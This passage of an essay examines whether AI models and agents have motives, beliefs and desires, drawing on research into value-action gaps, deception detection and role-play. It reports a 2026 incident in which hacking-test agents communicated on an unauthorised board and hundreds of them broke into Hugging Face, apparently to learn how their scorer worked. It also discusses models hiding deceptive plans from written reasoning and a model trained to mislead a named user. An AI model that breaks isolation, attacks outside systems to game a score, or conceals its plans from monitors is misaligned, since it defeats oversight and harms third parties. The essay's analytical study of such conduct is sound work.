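Other researchers have compared models' general statements with their choices in particular cases, much as LaPiere compared hotels' letters with what happened at the desk. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra asked models how much they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against those values. The models' choices often matched their stated values poorly, and the size of the gap varied considerably between models and situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Zhuojun Gu and colleagues, compared models' answers about general principles with their choices in concrete scenarios, and found that a small change in the format of a prompt could often reverse a choice.

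A model's choices may be the better guide to its behaviour. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) gave models dilemmas that set one value against another, and ranked each model's values by which ones it favoured. These rankings helped predict risky behaviour in a separate test.

But a model's choice in a dilemma is still only text. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that there is no clear line between acting and speaking for a language model in a conversation. When a person says one thing and does another, we usually trust the act because the person had to give something up to do it. When a model writes that it values honesty and then picks the dishonest answer in a story, both are statements, and it isn't obvious which to believe. The actions of an agent that can delete files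 or spend money are better evidence.

### A motive for a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

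Either motive would explain the break-in, just as either of the poisoner's motives would explain killing Charles. The two motives for breaking in may also be compatible, since an agent that wants a high score could use both the answers and knowledge of how the scorer works. Alternatively, an agent trained to find weaknesses in computer systems might attack any system it comes across out of habit, and one that joined late might have been following the others.

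METR's title names three kinds of evidence about the agents' motive: their actions, their reasoning and their messages to each other. Actions are the hardest to fake. If the agents came across answers and left them alone, that would be strong evidence that theft was not their aim. The agents can state an aim outright in their reasoning. Their messages show what they asked for and offered, but 700 agents reading the same board do not provide 700 independent pieces of evidence. If one agent wrote that they needed to understand the scorer, the others may have repeated it.

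Calling a motive the main one can also mean that most of the agents had it, or that it was the strongest of several motives in each of them. The difference matters to someone trying to prevent another attack, because keeping agents apart might be enough if a few had the motive and the rest followed, but it wouldn't be if nearly all of them had it independently.

### Whether written reasoning shows the motive

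Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, when there is no action yet to justify. This gives the reasoning an advantage as evidence of motive over the explanations in the choice blindness experiments, which people gave only after choosing.

Writing out its reasoning also seems to help settle what a model does next. Arghal and colleagues tried to predict their model's next move from its internal activity. They were right 42% of the time before the model had written its reasoning and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing.

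However, what a model writes can leave out what mattered. Smith and colleagues accept that the case is generally clear when a model plainly writes that it intends to deceive someone, but they worry about models that don't write it. If researchers assume that a model has no deceptive plan unless it writes one down, they will mislabel every unwritten plan as harmless, and a lie detector tested on those labels may only learn to spot deception that the model has admitted in writing. Models currently have trouble carrying out complicated plans without writing them down, but more capable ones may do more without writing, or learn that writing gets them caught.

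A model may also write a good reason and not act on it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with its blocks. When a model writes a story, the reasoning in it may be a character's.

Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning before it acts and see whether the action changes, which they can't do with people. For example, if an agent writes that it needs to find out how the scorer works, they can replace this with a sentence saying that it already knows. If the agent then acts exactly as before, the reason it gave probably didn't cause the action.

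### Whether these systems have beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like those in Smallville have beliefs and desires according to most theories of belief and desire. Dispositionalists hold that wanting something is being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner's invitations fit this view well. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. A desire to hold the party makes sense of the planner's conversations that day, which would otherwise seem unconnected.

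List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, recommends the same approach to AI systems, asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an intentional agent. He wouldn't rule out a system for being a computer, since people are intentional agents even though their cells are mindless.

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something also involves being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. On his view, an agent that behaves like a believer but has no conscious experiences is a borderline case of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether they were conscious.

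Role-play is a bigger problem for the interpretationist, because it affects behaviour itself. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from a test of honesty, in which it plays a secret agent guarding documents and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers told models given such prompts that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always went back to describing themselves as AI models. It is therefore much less clear that Gemini wanted to deceive anyone than that the secret agent it was playing wanted to hide the breach.

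A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt really changed its belief, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen".

Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's view of belief and think it often helps to say what a language model believes or wants, but they argue that this is harder to do reliably with models than with animals. We can be fairly sure that a hungry dog wants food, so we can infer what it believes from where it goes. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the goal and the belief, and both may change with the next prompt.

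The objection from instability seems right about language models but weaker against agents. The party planner kept the same goal all day, across dozens of conversations, because the goal stayed in its file. Someone who knew the goal could predict where the planner would go next. If someone deleted the goal from the file, the desire would presumably disappear, and nobody should expect to find it in another agent that runs on the same language model. So it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a particular agent, with its instructions and memory, for as long as these last. It makes much less sense to ask what the language model itself wants, unless the same preference shows up in every role it plays.

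### Changing the information or the goal

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Zachary Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents as systems that would act differently if they knew that their actions affected the world differently. This definition is close to the belief criterion that Heyes and Dickinson applied to rats, and researchers can test for it in the same way.

Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned to respond that way to the name without trying to mislead her.

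Arghal and colleagues have already run part of such a test. In one maze the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so every time. In another they removed the door but left the key, and the agent picked up the key in only 17% of runs. So it mostly did what was useful for reaching the goal. But in that maze, 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the useless key, and when two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, going for the useless key resembles eating stale popcorn out of habit.

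Removing the door changed both the maze and the agent's information about it. The experimenter could test belief alone by leaving the maze unchanged and giving the agent false information about it, and test desire alone by keeping the information the same and changing the goal.

| What the agent learns | Goal | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The door is locked | Reach the exit | Fetch the key, then go to the exit |
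| The door is open | Reach the exit | Go straight to the exit |
| The door is locked | Reach the window | Go straight to the window |
| The door is open | Reach the window | Go straight to the window |

Suppose the window is on the agent's side of the door. An agent that likes keys would fetch the key in all four cases. An agent that had learned to fetch a key whenever it read "locked" would also fetch it in the third case. Only an agent that combined the information with the goal would get all four cases right. The experimenter should use mazes and wordings unlike any in the agent's training.

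Role-play makes it harder to change only one thing. If the experimenter writes in the prompt that the door is locked, the agent may treat this as an instruction to act out a story about a locked door. She would do better to let the agent find out for itself, for example by reading a maintenance log that it already has reason to open. She can also ask whether the agent thinks the scenario is real, but the question may make it suspicious, so she should ask only after it has acted, or ask a separate copy.

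Researchers could test METR's conclusion in a similar way by running copies of the agents in a sealed simulation of the same test. They would give a random half of the agents a full description of how the scorer works, then give the answers to a random half of each group. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, those with the description should stop breaking in, whether or not they have the answers. If they wanted the answers, having the answers should stop them instead. If either one is enough to stop them, they probably wanted a high score and didn't mind how they got it. If they break in just as often with both, they had some other motive. Keeping some of the agents off the message board would show how many were only following the rest.
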